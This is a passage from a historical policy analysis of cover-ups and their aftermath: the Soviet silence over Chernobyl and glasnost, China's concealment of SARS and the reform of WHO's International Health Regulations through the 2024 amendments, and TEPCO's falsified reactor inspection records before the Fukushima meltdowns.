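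Gorbachev made the strongest claim for Chernobyl's effect on Soviet politics. Twenty years later he called the accident a "historic turning point" that, more than anything else, had made much greater freedom of expression possible, "to the point that the system as we knew it could no longer continue." The historian Serhii Plokhy also traces the origins of glasnost to the period after the accident. The argument is that the leadership tried secrecy, failed in front of the whole world, and learned that secrecy no longer worked.

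Gorbachev announced glasnost in February 1986, two months before the explosion, so the disaster did not prompt the announcement, as Hushtyn (2021) shows in *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened*. Savranskaya argues that glasnost also influenced the response to Chernobyl. She sees its effect in the Politburo session of 3 July, where members disagreed and questioned the leadership unusually openly, and she attributes the later grass-roots criticism to the shock of Chernobyl in an atmosphere that Gorbachev had already created. Gorbachev's own testimony needs some caution because he presents himself as a reformer who learned from the disaster, when he may have ordered the silence.

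There is better support for a weaker claim, that the exposure sped up glasnost. The CIA concluded in December 1987 that the policy had been "only in its infancy" when the reactor exploded, and that the embarrassment gave it extra impetus. Articles in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, argued that a lack of information had encouraged harmful rumours. Fedor Burlatsky, a journalist who supported Gorbachev, said that the media's early silence had cost the government credibility. The press then began to report other disasters promptly. When the passenger ship *Admiral Nakhimov* sank in August 1986, the media covered the accident and the punishment of those responsible. They also reported explosions in coal mines and a train collision that killed 40 people. By contrast, the Soviet government had said nothing after shooting down a Korean airliner in 1983 until foreign pressure forced an admission.

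Openness about ships and trains did not extend to Chernobyl. The government never released its full Vienna report to Soviet citizens, although foreigners could read it easily. A 20-page summary appeared that November in two technical journals with small circulations. In April 1987, two journalists complained in the weekly *Moscow News* that information about the accident was becoming harder to get. In July, officials invited foreign reporters to the trial of the plant's managers but barred them on the second day, probably to keep testimony about the reactor's design out of the news. In November 1988, the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev to protest that officials were obstructing a nuclear engineer's account of the disaster.

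There were exceptions, such as *Warning*, a documentary shown to Soviet audiences on the first anniversary, in which a health worker from Pripyat accused local officials of a cover-up. But criticism of local officials suited Gorbachev. He used the disaster to ease out three elderly members of the Central Committee, including the 88-year-old minister in charge of the military nuclear programme. Aspects of History's *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster* calls this scapegoating and his attack on the nuclear establishment unfair. Six plant managers went to labour camps for two to ten years, and the party expelled 27 officials. According to the CIA, the party acted against them for contributing to the accident or neglecting evacuees, and the listed offences do not include hiding the accident from the public. Shcherbitsky, who had withheld information from Kiev's residents, stayed in office.

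Many people blamed the leadership anyway. A Kiev resident accused officials of postponing the announcement until after May Day to show happy people dancing in the streets. Others in the city joked that the marchers' faces had been "radiating." More than a year later, people in the affected regions still criticised the concealment, and some thought it proved that glasnost was insincere. Elsewhere, many accepted the official explanation and blamed the West for the panic. The agency had no opinion polls and relied on travellers, informants and letters in the Soviet press, so it could show that such anger existed but not how common it was.

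Comparing the cover-up with prompt disclosure is especially hard here, because announcing the accident on 26 April would itself have been an act of glasnost. Gorbachev could have cited the announcement as a success for the new policy, and other officials might have blamed openness for any panic that followed. The delay in disclosing the accident gave reformers a good example of the harm secrecy did. It probably helped them win an argument they had already started, but Gorbachev also had economic and political reasons, unrelated to Chernobyl, for wanting more criticism of the bureaucracy.

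### The revelations of 1989

Public pressure changed some nuclear projects before most people knew how far the contamination had spread. About 60 members of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences signed a petition against completing two more reactors at Chernobyl, and Moscow shelved the reactors when the petition was about to appear in print. Valery Legasov, a leading Soviet nuclear scientist who had helped investigate the accident, said that public opposition had also stopped nuclear plants near Minsk and Odessa. The government still kept its target of doubling nuclear electricity by 1990. Opposition had also begun before the cover-up. A week before the explosion, the academy's president, Boris Paton, publicly called for a review of where Ukraine's reactors were being built.

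Most people did not know that the fallout had landed in patches. The evacuation zone extended 30 kilometres from the plant, but rain on 27 and 28 April had brought radioactive material down on the Mogilev region of Belarus, 320 kilometres away. Officials there closed wells, scraped away soil and banned local milk and meat. They sent the children away but told the adults very little about the danger. Soviet scientists warned Gorbachev in a confidential report that some evacuees were living in contaminated places outside the zone.

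In early 1989, Soviet newspapers printed maps of this contamination, and people learned that they had been living with it for almost three years. Swedish measurements had exposed the accident in 1986 and forced the Soviet government to admit it. The maps now showed people in Belarus and Ukraine that their own government had left them in danger, and they could ask which of their illnesses a warning might have prevented.

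Political movements took up the grievance at once. The Belarusian Popular Front, which held its founding congress that June, led a march about Chernobyl through Minsk in September. In Ukraine, the environmental association Green World campaigned against nuclear power, and the new popular movement Rukh used the disaster as an example of the harm rule from Moscow had done to the republic. Also in 1989, Ukrainian liquidators, the workers who had cleaned up after the accident, tried to set up an organisation across the Soviet Union to monitor the work and the money. The regional party committee reported on them to Moscow and noted that their founder had three previous party reprimands.

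The timing suggests the maps mattered. Up to the end of 1987, the CIA found less protest over Chernobyl in Ukraine and Belarus, which had received much of the fallout, than in the Baltic republics, where people resented being conscripted for the clean-up. But all protest had become safer by 1989, and the Soviet Union had just held its first competitive elections in decades. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania built large national movements in 1988 without a comparable discovery about radiation. Ukrainians and Belarusians would probably have formed popular fronts anyway, but the hidden contamination gave them an issue that concerned people with little interest in language or history.

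In Ukraine, the issue became who should control the reactors. In the summer of 1991 its parliament claimed primary authority over nuclear installations in the republic, and the CIA's *Ukraine* (1991) described the management of Chernobyl as an emotionally charged question for the new state. The memo predicted that Ukraine would keep deferring to Russia on some technical decisions.

The most damaging documents came out later still. After the failed coup of August 1991, Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist from the Ukrainian city of Zhytomyr who had become a member of the Soviet parliament, obtained the secret minutes of the Politburo's Chernobyl group. They showed that 10,198 people were in hospital on 12 May 1986, 345 with symptoms of radiation sickness. Four days earlier, the Health Ministry had raised the permitted exposure for the population tenfold. In her essay for the National Security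 Archive, Yaroshinskaya argues that hospitals then discharged patients because of the new limit, but the minutes she quotes do not give the hospitals' reasons. The minutes also include a recommendation to spread contaminated meat around the country as widely as possible, mixing one part with ten parts of normal meat in sausages and tins.

In December 1991, Yaroshinskaya saw workers loading the deputies' archives into cars and decided to copy the minutes. The Soviet Union ceased to exist that month, so its citizens never had the chance to hold it to account for what the minutes contained.

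## SARS, 2003: China's hidden cases and the new International Health Regulations

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new form of pneumonia, broke out in southern China in November 2002. Chinese officials kept much of the outbreak secret for months, and by summer 2003 SARS had infected about 8,000 people worldwide and killed nearly 800. In 2005 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted new International Health Regulations, which set out when countries must report dangerous outbreaks. WHO had been rewriting the old regulations since 1995, so drafts exist from before and after the cover-up was exposed. These drafts make it easier to tell what the cover-up changed here than in the Chernobyl conventions.

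### Secrecy in Guangdong and Beijing

The first known patients fell ill in Guangdong province in mid-November. *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (Huang, 2004) shows that some of the delay that followed was ordinary confusion. On 27 January 2003, a team of experts sent the provincial health bureau a report marked "top secret." Nobody authorized to open it was available for three days. The bureau then sent a bulletin to the province's hospitals, but most of their staff were on holiday for the Chinese New Year. The report didn't mention signs that the disease was especially contagious.

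Chinese law made this worse by treating an outbreak of infectious disease as a state secret until the Ministry of Health announced it. Doctors and journalists who discussed an outbreak before then risked punishment, and Guangdong's officials could not share the report with other provinces or with Hong Kong. From 8 February, people in the provincial capital texted each other about a "deadly flu," and pharmacies soon sold out of antibiotics.

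On 11 February, nearly three months after the first cases, Guangdong province admitted to 305 cases. The ministry gave WHO the same figure that day, along with five deaths, according to WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations*, a May 2003 report on the epidemic. On 14 February, WHO was told that the outbreak was coming under control. When some newspapers questioned the government's handling of it, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped their coverage on 23 February. Around the same time, a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong infected people at a Hong Kong hotel, which led to outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March.

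The evidence of deliberate concealment is stronger for Beijing. In early March, the city's military hospitals briefed staff about SARS but told them not to publicise it, because the National People's Congress, China's parliament, was about to meet. City officials hid the scale of the outbreak from the public and from the Communist Party's leaders. The military hospitals also withheld their figures from the Ministry of Health until mid-April. On 2 April the cabinet, relying on a ministry briefing, declared that SARS was under "effective control." WHO's experts waited more than a week for permission to visit Guangdong, and could not inspect Beijing's military hospitals until 9 April.

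Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at one of those hospitals, was furious when the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told a news conference that China was safe. The minister had admitted to 12 cases in Beijing, but Jiang knew of about 60 in a single military hospital. He emailed two television stations, but neither pursued the story. *Time* magazine published it on its website on 9 April.

On 17 April, the party's highest body, the Politburo Standing Committee, warned officials against covering up cases and demanded accurate reporting. Three days later, the government dismissed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong. It also admitted that the capital had more than 300 confirmed cases, after previously reporting 37.

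### Punishment and reform inside China

The government faced other pressures besides Jiang's email. A week before *Time* published his account, WHO had advised against travel to Hong Kong or Guangdong, the first such advice in its history. About 41% of city residents had already heard about the disease through unofficial channels. The epidemic in Beijing was also growing, and the government would soon have had to respond whatever Jiang did. But Zhang had personally given the public a false account, and he would probably not have lost his job so quickly if he had reported the same outbreak honestly.

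By one estimate, the party had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials by the end of May, officially for a "slack" response to the epidemic. Guangdong's party secretary, Zhang Dejiang, kept his post and later joined the Politburo Standing Committee. As after Chernobyl, national leaders could present themselves as putting things right, though in this case city officials really had deceived them.

Some of the reforms addressed concealment directly. Regulations issued on 12 May required officials to report health emergencies promptly and truthfully. The government also started an internet-based system that let hospitals report suspected cases straight to the ministry and the national disease control centre, which made it harder for local officials to delay the information. Other measures had more to do with weak hospitals than with lying, such as 6.8 billion yuan (about $850 million) for a network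 of disease control centres. The government would probably have spent that money after an honestly reported epidemic of the same size too.

The new rules did not give the public a right to be informed. The day they came out, a Beijing newspaper reported that people who spread "rumors" about SARS could go to prison for up to five years. Huang also points out that the campaign gave officials a new reason to lie, because the party made them personally responsible for the number of cases in their area, whatever the state of its hospitals. Officials continued to manipulate the figures after 17 April.

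### Why China had no duty to report SARS

The International Health Regulations then in force dated from 1969 and covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Fidler (2004), in *SARS*, concludes that China had no legal obligation to report SARS to WHO or to any other country, and no express duty to cooperate with WHO. The old rules also required WHO to rely only on information from governments for its surveillance, so if a government said nothing, WHO had little official basis for contradicting it.

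Heimer (2018) explains in *The uses of disorder in negotiated information orders* that the 1969 rules contained a bargain. Countries promised to report outbreaks, and in return other countries promised to keep their restrictions on trade and travel moderate. Neither side reliably kept its promise. Governments hid even the diseases they had to report, because they feared losing trade and tourists, and other governments often overreacted to the outbreaks they heard about.

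Heimer argues that many governments had meanwhile come to expect more openness than the treaty required. They condemned China for breaking this informal norm, although it had broken no rule. The scandal was useful to reformers because a cover-up that breaks no rule shows which rule is missing, and governments can add one without first deciding how to punish anybody.

### Drafts from before and after the exposure

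The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, called for a revision of the International Health Regulations in 1995, after outbreaks of cholera in South America and plague in India and the emergence of diseases such as Ebola. WHO first tried replacing the list of diseases with a list of syndromes, or sets of symptoms, that countries would report at once. It tested this approach in 22 countries and concluded that it did not suit a legal instrument.

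The Assembly then supported a broader approach in WHO's *Global health security* (2001), a resolution that backed work on criteria for an international health emergency. It asked countries to name an office responsible for the regulations and to help verify information about emergencies. Heimer says the Assembly also endorsed WHO's use of unofficial information in 2001, but the resolution does not mention it explicitly. Fidler reports that by 2002 WHO had proposed that countries report emergencies instead of listed diseases and that WHO use information from non-governmental sources.

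WHO was already using unofficial information informally. ProMED-mail, an email network founded in 1994, circulated reports from medical workers, and a Canadian system called GPHIN searched the world's news for signs of outbreaks. Officials could use these reports to ask a government awkward questions. But the secretariat was still cautious about them in WHO's progress report of 24 March 2003, where it listed avoiding the stigma and economic damage that false reports from unofficial sources could cause as one of three main challenges. The progress report doesn't mention SARS, although WHO had issued its global alert 12 days earlier. China was one of six countries that had sent written comments on the proposals.

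The resolution that governments were preparing for the May 2003 Assembly changed a great deal within four months. WHO's January draft set 2005 as the date for adopting the new regulations but gave WHO no new powers in the meantime. On 16 May, five weeks after *Time* published Jiang's account, WHO's revised draft cited SARS and added several powers that the director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, had suggested. The Assembly accepted most of these powers on 28 May, but the final text protected governments more than the revised draft had.

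| Power | January draft | Draft of 16 May | Final text, 28 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using unofficial reports | Not mentioned | WHO takes them into account and checks them | Same |
| Alerting other countries | Not mentioned | WHO informs the affected government first | WHO informs the government first and follows criteria developed with member states |
| Studying an outbreak on the spot | Not mentioned | WHO informs the government first | WHO works with national authorities |

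The Assembly let WHO use unofficial information without new conditions, but did not let it investigate on its own authority. WHO's announcement of the vote, *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003), makes the power to investigate sound stronger than it was.

Of the changes in the new regulations, WHO's use of unofficial reports is the one best explained by concealment. WHO would have much less need for other sources if it could rely on governments to report outbreaks. The idea of using unofficial reports was older than SARS, but after Beijing's false figures governments could not easily argue that official figures were enough.

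### What the 2005 regulations require

The Assembly adopted the new regulations on 23 May 2005, and they came into force in June 2007. They are binding on every WHO member that does not reject them, without the ratification that an ordinary treaty needs. Five articles deal with the problems that SARS had exposed:

- **Notification (Article 6).** A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern." This means an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Two positive answers are enough to require notification. Even a single case of SARS always requires it.
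- **Unofficial sources (Article 9).** WHO may take account of reports from other sources, such as doctors and the press. Before acting on them, it must consult the country concerned and try to get the report verified. It can keep the source confidential where this is justified.
- **Verification (Article 10).** When WHO asks about such a report, the country must send a first reply or acknowledgement within 24 hours. If it refuses WHO's offer to help assess the danger, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk is great enough.
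- **Sharing information (Article 11).** WHO passes on to other governments, in confidence, what they need to protect themselves. It generally can't circulate a country's own notification until certain conditions are met, for example when it has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally. This gives some protection to governments that report early.
- **Declaring an emergency (Article 12).** The director-general decides whether an event is an international emergency, after consulting the affected country and a committee of experts. The country can object but has no veto.

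Under these rules, WHO could have used the text messages from Guangdong to demand an answer within a day, but it still could not have sent experts into the province without China's permission.

### Other reasons for the reform

The concealment was one of several pressures on governments. By early May 2003, 30 countries had reported more than 7,000 probable cases, and a disease spreading this fast would have worried their governments even if China had reported it immediately. The Assembly's resolution refers to the "emergence and rapid international spread" of SARS and does not mention concealment or China. Diplomats may have been polite, as they were to the Soviet Union in 1986, but the spread of the disease was reason enough for reform.

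SARS also caused economic losses, which one early estimate put at about $40 billion for 2003, though later research found a much smaller effect. These losses gave governments a reason to want earlier warnings about outbreaks in other countries, but also a reason to hide their own and to limit WHO's power to issue travel warnings. The safeguards that the Assembly added to the May draft fit this second concern.

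Heimer puts more weight on technology. Mobile phones and email were making outbreaks harder to hide, and WHO says that more than 60% of its first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. The old rules would probably have become unworkable even without SARS, but better surveillance did not make the reform inevitable. Many accounts credit GPHIN with picking up news of an outbreak in China in late November 2002, more than three months before WHO's global alert, but early signals were of limited use while WHO could not make governments respond.

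WHO's own conduct also mattered. It issued travel advice about particular places without express legal authority, and Fidler regards the Assembly's approval of this in May 2003 as a break with the past. The secretariat had also been drafting new rules for years, so it had a solution ready when SARS drew political attention, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. Fidler says the revision had been obscure and going badly before the epidemic, but the Assembly adopted the regulations in the year the January draft had planned. SARS probably kept the revision on schedule rather than bringing it forward. By 2005 governments were also worried about avian flu, which a UN report of the vote, *Assembly Approves New Health Emergency Regulations* (Scoop), mentions alongside SARS.

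Vietnam's response suggests what prompt disclosure might have achieved. Once its officials were persuaded that an outbreak at a private hospital in Hanoi was a public matter, they reported it openly and asked for WHO's help. On 28 April, Vietnam became the first country to stop local transmission. Heimer thinks prompt reporting of the first suspicious cases would likely have kept SARS inside Guangdong. It might then have been just another of the roughly 50 internationally important outbreaks WHO handles each year, few of which change international law.

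The cover-up therefore strengthened the international response mostly by letting the epidemic grow. If China had promptly reported an epidemic of the same size, it would probably still have led to new regulations around 2005, with a duty to report emergencies of any kind. But the provisions on unofficial sources and verification would have been harder to pass.

### Weak compliance and the dispute over COVID-19

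The new regulations had no fines or other sanctions for a country that failed to report. They required governments to build the laboratories and surveillance systems needed to detect outbreaks, but by late 2014 only about a third had told WHO they had done so. That year, WHO waited until August to declare an emergency over the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which it had known about since March.

COVID-19 was a harder test, because it began in China with a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases, much as SARS had. On 31 December 2019, WHO's staff found a notice about the cases on the Wuhan health commission's website, and its surveillance system picked up a ProMED report about them. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the regulations allow. But the use of unofficial sources had worked as its supporters hoped, and WHO had found out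 within about a month of the first known cases, compared with nearly three months for SARS.

What Chinese officials hid after that is still in dispute. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus days before a team in Shanghai published the genome on 11 January without official permission. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. China's government maintains that it reported openly and promptly. Some of the delay may have come from scientific uncertainty or local officials' reluctance to pass on bad news. In February 2020, while the epidemic was still under way, the party again removed officials, replacing its leaders in Wuhan and the surrounding province of Hubei.

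WHO publicly praised China's cooperation in January 2020. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency, and the director-general declared one on 30 January. An independent panel, which WHO set up at its members' request, later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the committee's first meeting. In May 2021 the panel recommended letting WHO publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and investigate them at short notice. The World Health Assembly's resolution that month did not endorse those powers, according to BSS, Bangladesh's national news agency.

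### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

Governments spent the next three years negotiating changes to the 2005 regulations. Early in 2022 the United States proposed letting WHO act on unofficial reports without first consulting the country concerned. The Assembly adopted amendments on 1 June 2024, after the talks had nearly collapsed. The list of amended articles in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, does not include Article 9, which still requires WHO to consult the country first.

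The amendments changed the articles on notification, verification, sharing information and declaring emergencies. They introduced a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency," and a committee of member states to help carry out the regulations. They did not give WHO the right to enter a country uninvited, and they set no penalties for governments that hide an outbreak. They came into force on 19 September 2025, but the United States had formally rejected them, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental research body. In all, 11 of the 196 parties rejected them and remain under the earlier version, reports New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper.

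The new committee first met from 31 August to 2 September 2026. Its draft terms of reference describe its work as "collaboration and peer-learning," which falls well short of enforcement. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), of the advocacy group Third World Network, object that the draft would also weaken member states' oversight of WHO's secretariat.

The Assembly adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Unlike the regulations, it needs ratification, and countries can't start ratifying it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and medicines developed from them. They had still not agreed when talks resumed on 2 November 2026 (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). Later that month, they reaffirmed their aim to finish the annex for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment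 to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

The dispute over the annex is mostly about what countries will receive in return for sharing pathogens. African governments want access to pathogens and a share in the benefits to have equal standing, and Pakistan's delegate said countries would share quickly "when they can see what comes back." They have reason to be wary. Indonesia once withheld flu samples because it received no share of the income from vaccines that companies developed from them. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days. A government that expects similar bans has a motive to hide an outbreak, even if the regulations require it to report one.

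COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people as SARS, yet it did much less to strengthen countries' duty to report outbreaks. One reason is that the facts remained contested. In 2003, the Chinese government published figures that confirmed the undercount of SARS cases, but it has never accepted that it concealed COVID-19 from the world. The accusation also became part of a wider quarrel between China and the United States. Other governments had their own mistakes to defend, and many cared more about who would get vaccines.

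The law had also changed by 2020. After SARS, governments could add the missing duty to report such outbreaks without giving up much right away. Once that duty existed, a stronger response to concealment would have meant inspections or penalties that any government might one day face itself.

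## TEPCO: falsified reactor records before Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) spent years hiding cracks in its nuclear reactors from the government. After the deceit became public in August 2002, its leaders resigned, the company had to shut all 17 of its reactors for checks, and Japan rewrote its inspection rules. TEPCO's deceit had injured nobody, unlike the Soviet silence over Chernobyl, so the response was almost entirely to the deceit. But the new rules did little about tsunamis or long power cuts. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi, one of the plants with falsified records, and three reactors melted down.

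### The hidden cracks and the tip-off

TEPCO and its contractors found most of the cracks in the late 1980s and 1990s, during inspections that the law left to the company. Many were in core shrouds, the steel cylinders that surround the fuel and guide cooling water past it. According to TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)*, the English versions of inspection reports often mentioned the cracks while the Japanese versions left them out. At Fukushima Daiichi's reactor 1, the company clamped a cracked pipe that sprays cooling water onto the core and painted the clamps black so nobody would notice them. In 1998, after an anonymous tip, ministry inspectors came to check reactor 2. TEPCO deleted the cracks from its report and hid others with a metal plate.

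TEPCO eventually examined 29 suspected cases at its three nuclear plants and admitted improper conduct in 16. The other 13 mostly involved worn or cracked parts that the company had reported or thought too minor to report. One concerned a set of wrenches that a contractor had lost inside a reactor.

The trade magazine Modern Power Systems summarised the motives TEPCO gave in autumn 2002. Maintenance staff wanted to finish inspections on time and restart their reactors, and they thought they need not report problems that didn't affect safety. Japan also had no standard for how large a crack an operating reactor could safely have, so reporting even a harmless one could mean a long shutdown.

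In July 2000, a former inspector for the American manufacturer General Electric (GE) reported his suspicions to the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* records that the ministry phoned the company on 4 July and asked it to check his claims, and that TEPCO replied in writing the next day. In January 2001, a new regulator inside the same ministry, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), took over the case and kept sending TEPCO questions. That June, NISA suggested that TEPCO ask GE for information. GE answered that the manager responsible had left.

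Some of Modern Power Systems' sources said NISA could not confirm the first allegations because TEPCO had destroyed the records and repaired the equipment. But NISA stayed in contact with the inspector, who told it about another case. According to one source, the ministry did not approach GE until November 2001. GE still had copies of some of the missing documents, and by May 2002 it had told TEPCO about 24 more possible cases. NISA made the affair public on 29 August, more than two years after the tip.

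In its *National Report of Japan for the Third Review Meeting* (2004), the Japanese government blamed the delay on poor records and the age of the events. These were real obstacles, but the ministry had made its task harder by asking TEPCO to check the accusation against itself. In Nuke Info Tokyo's *Govt Agency Proposes “Defects Standards” and Citizens Against the Plan*, the anti-nuclear campaigner Hideyuki Ban objected that the official review of NISA's conduct held nobody responsible. There is no good evidence that NISA meant to keep the cracks secret, so its two-year delay looks more like slow reporting than a second cover-up.

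### Punishment for a harm that hurt nobody

On 2 September 2002, before its internal investigation had finished, TEPCO announced that its chairman, its president, the executive vice-president in charge of nuclear power and two counsellors would resign. A more serious deception came out in October. In 1991 and 1992, while government inspectors were present, TEPCO had falsified leak tests on reactor 1 at Fukushima Daiichi. The tests checked the containment, the outer vessel that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. NISA suspended the reactor's operation for a year and ordered leak tests on TEPCO's other reactors, and by April 2003 all 17 of the company's reactors stood idle. The output of Japan's nuclear plants fell from more than 80% of capacity to 59.7% in the 2003 financial year.

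Modern Power Systems reported that three other companies, Chubu Electric, Tohoku Electric and Japan Atomic Power, had also failed to tell regulators about cracks. But according to Japan's national report, NISA found no falsified inspection records at other companies, perhaps because it did not count omissions as falsification. The governor of Fukui prefecture withdrew his approval for two new Japan Atomic Power reactors, citing a "loss of trust," and TEPCO postponed four new reactors of its own.

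TEPCO's own list helps show what prompt disclosure would have led to, because the company did report some cracks. In 1987 it told the ministry about cracked bolts at Fukushima Daiichi and replaced them, and in 1994 it reported the longest cracks in reactor 2's shroud and repaired them. Nobody resigned, and the rest of its reactors kept running. NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, later judged that the hidden cracks posed no immediate danger either. The commission also concluded that the containment of reactor 1 leaked within the permitted limit.

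If TEPCO had reported all the cracks when it found them, it would probably have faced expensive repairs and some local protest. The exposed cover-up therefore brought far more punishment than prompt disclosure would have. Anger explains only part of the response, however. NISA could no longer trust the leak tests, so it had to stop the reactors and run new tests to know whether the containments were sound.

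### The reforms of 2003

Parliament amended the nuclear laws in December 2002, less than four months after the exposure, and most of the new system took effect in October 2003. Some change was already on the way, because NISA had asked its advisers in June 2002 to study how to make regulation more effective and efficient. According to the national report, the scandal "expedited" the change.

Several reforms dealt with the deceit. Companies had run their inspections as they liked, but the law now required them to inspect at least every 13 months and keep the results. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a new body with about 420 staff, checked how companies carried out these inspections and chose what to examine without notice. A company could now face a fine 100 times as large as an individual's, and people who evaded an official inspection could go to prison. Whistleblowers could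 take allegations to the Nuclear Safety Commission as well as to NISA.

The reforms also let reactors run with known cracks. Companies had to measure a crack with ultrasound, estimate how it would grow and show that the part would remain strong enough. The new law relied on a standard that the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers had first produced in 2000. The electricity companies had wanted such a rule before the scandal, but Ban writes that they and the regulators had agreed it would be hard to introduce while residents were so opposed to any extra radioactivity. Toshiaki Enomoto, the vice-president who resigned from TEPCO, blamed "a strong social and environmental mood against nuclear energy." Ban thought the companies now needed the rule to cut costs because the government was opening the electricity market to competition.

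The companies had a reasonable case. Many Western countries had long had such standards, and a rule that made harmless cracks expensive to report gave companies a reason to hide them. But Ban warned that a reactor could now keep running with a shroud cracked around half its circumference, and the Fukushima prefectural assembly voted on 11 October 2002 to oppose the plan. The industry got a rule it had not dared to propose openly because its own dishonesty had caused a scandal. In Kingdon's terms, the scandal opened a policy window for a solution that was already prepared.

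The governor of Aomori prefecture asked the government to take NISA out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and citizens' groups wanted it to be completely independent. The scandal had given them a good argument, because the ministry had passed the inspector's accusation to the company he was accusing. The government still kept NISA in the ministry.

### More admissions in 2006 and 2007

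In late 2006, after new cases of falsified data, NISA ordered power companies to search their past records. The companies found much that they had missed or kept back in 2002. Hokuriku Electric admitted hiding an unplanned nuclear chain reaction at its Shika plant in 1999, and TEPCO reported that one had probably happened at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978. Both incidents were worse than most of the cracks. The companies disclosed them years late and under orders, which differs somewhat from how TEPCO was exposed in 2002.

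This time the government saw less need for reform. In *Toward Recovery of the Public's Confidence* (2007), Japan's Atomic Energy Commission accepted NISA's conclusion that the 2003 inspection system was working, because nobody had reported illegal falsification since it began. That was weak evidence, because it came from companies that had just revealed long-hidden misconduct. The commission asked for more openness and better explanations to the public. The new revelations were easier to treat as old misconduct that the 2003 reforms had already dealt with.

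TEPCO soon gave more reason for doubt. Eco-Business' *Power company failed to maintain safety checks* describes a report that the company submitted on 28 February 2011, less than two weeks before the tsunami. In it, the company admitted that it had not inspected 33 pieces of equipment at Fukushima Daiichi and that inspectors had faked records to make cursory checks look thorough. One electrical panel had not been examined for 11 years.

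### Why the reforms missed the tsunami

On 31 July 2002, the government's earthquake research headquarters warned that a large earthquake of the kind that causes unusually big tsunamis could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Four weeks later, NISA announced TEPCO's falsifications, and its officials turned their attention to inspection records.

*Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, from the government's inquiry into the 2011 disaster, explains one effect of this. Companies reviewed the safety of each reactor every ten years. Each review included a probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how likely different chains of failures are to damage the core. Until 2003 the whole review was voluntary, but NISA asked outside experts to comment on the assessments and on companies' plans for severe accidents. After the scandal, NISA made the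 review compulsory but left the assessment voluntary and stopped evaluating its contents. Its inspectors then mainly checked that companies had followed their own procedures. A NISA official told the inquiry that he had worried about losing the chance to examine the assessments directly, but had thought a legal duty would make companies do the reviews properly.

Shunsuke Kondo, a nuclear engineer, told the inquiry that NISA's officials had been "completely preoccupied" with the credibility of regulation and with checking records. He had intended the second round of reviews to cover earthquakes and other external dangers. If he was right, the scandal made severe-accident regulation worse, and prompt disclosure of the cracks might have left officials more time to work on it. But Kondo had chaired the committee that recommended making the reviews compulsory, and he was speaking after the meltdowns,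 so he had a reason to blame the officials.

Regulators might well have overlooked the tsunami risk even without the scandal. Since 1992, Japan's plans for severe accidents had covered only failures that began inside the plant. The country's nuclear engineers did not publish a standard method for assessing earthquake risk until 2007, and Kondo said his committee on safety goals had never discussed tsunamis. Seismologists disagreed about the July 2002 earthquake warning, and in 2006 a government disaster panel left such an earthquake off Fukushima out of its planning because none had been recorded there.

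The companies and the regulator also had a political reason to avoid the subject. Officials had assured people who lived nearby that the plants were safe, and Nobuaki Terasaka, NISA's head at the time of the disaster, said it was very hard to explain any remaining risk to them. Unlike keeping better records, planning for a complete loss of power meant explaining that risk. TEPCO's procedures assumed that Fukushima Daiichi could last eight hours without power, but the 2011 blackout lasted for days.

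TEPCO later gave a similar explanation for its failures, admitting that it had neglected measures against severe accidents while it was obsessed with fixing minor problems to improve its operating record (Claims Journal, 2012).

The 2002 exposure did not reveal how vulnerable Fukushima Daiichi was to tsunamis. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences, but the company gave NISA that figure only on 7 March 2011. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) describes how criminal investigations and trials later showed that TEPCO's managers had put off measures against tsunamis. Some of them may have wanted better evidence before spending the money, as they said. But if they deliberately kept the estimate from the regulator, that secret was far more dangerous than the cracks, and nobody exposed it in time.

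### The inquiries and the regulator of 2012

The meltdowns forced about 160,000 people to leave their homes. Parliament's inquiry called the accident "the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO," according to DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012). It mainly criticised NISA for letting the industry decide what to do and when. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the inquiry faulted NISA for leaving severe-accident measures voluntary and allowing delays in earthquake checks. In 2006 NISA had asked for the results by 2009, but TEPCO's 2009 interim reports were incomplete.

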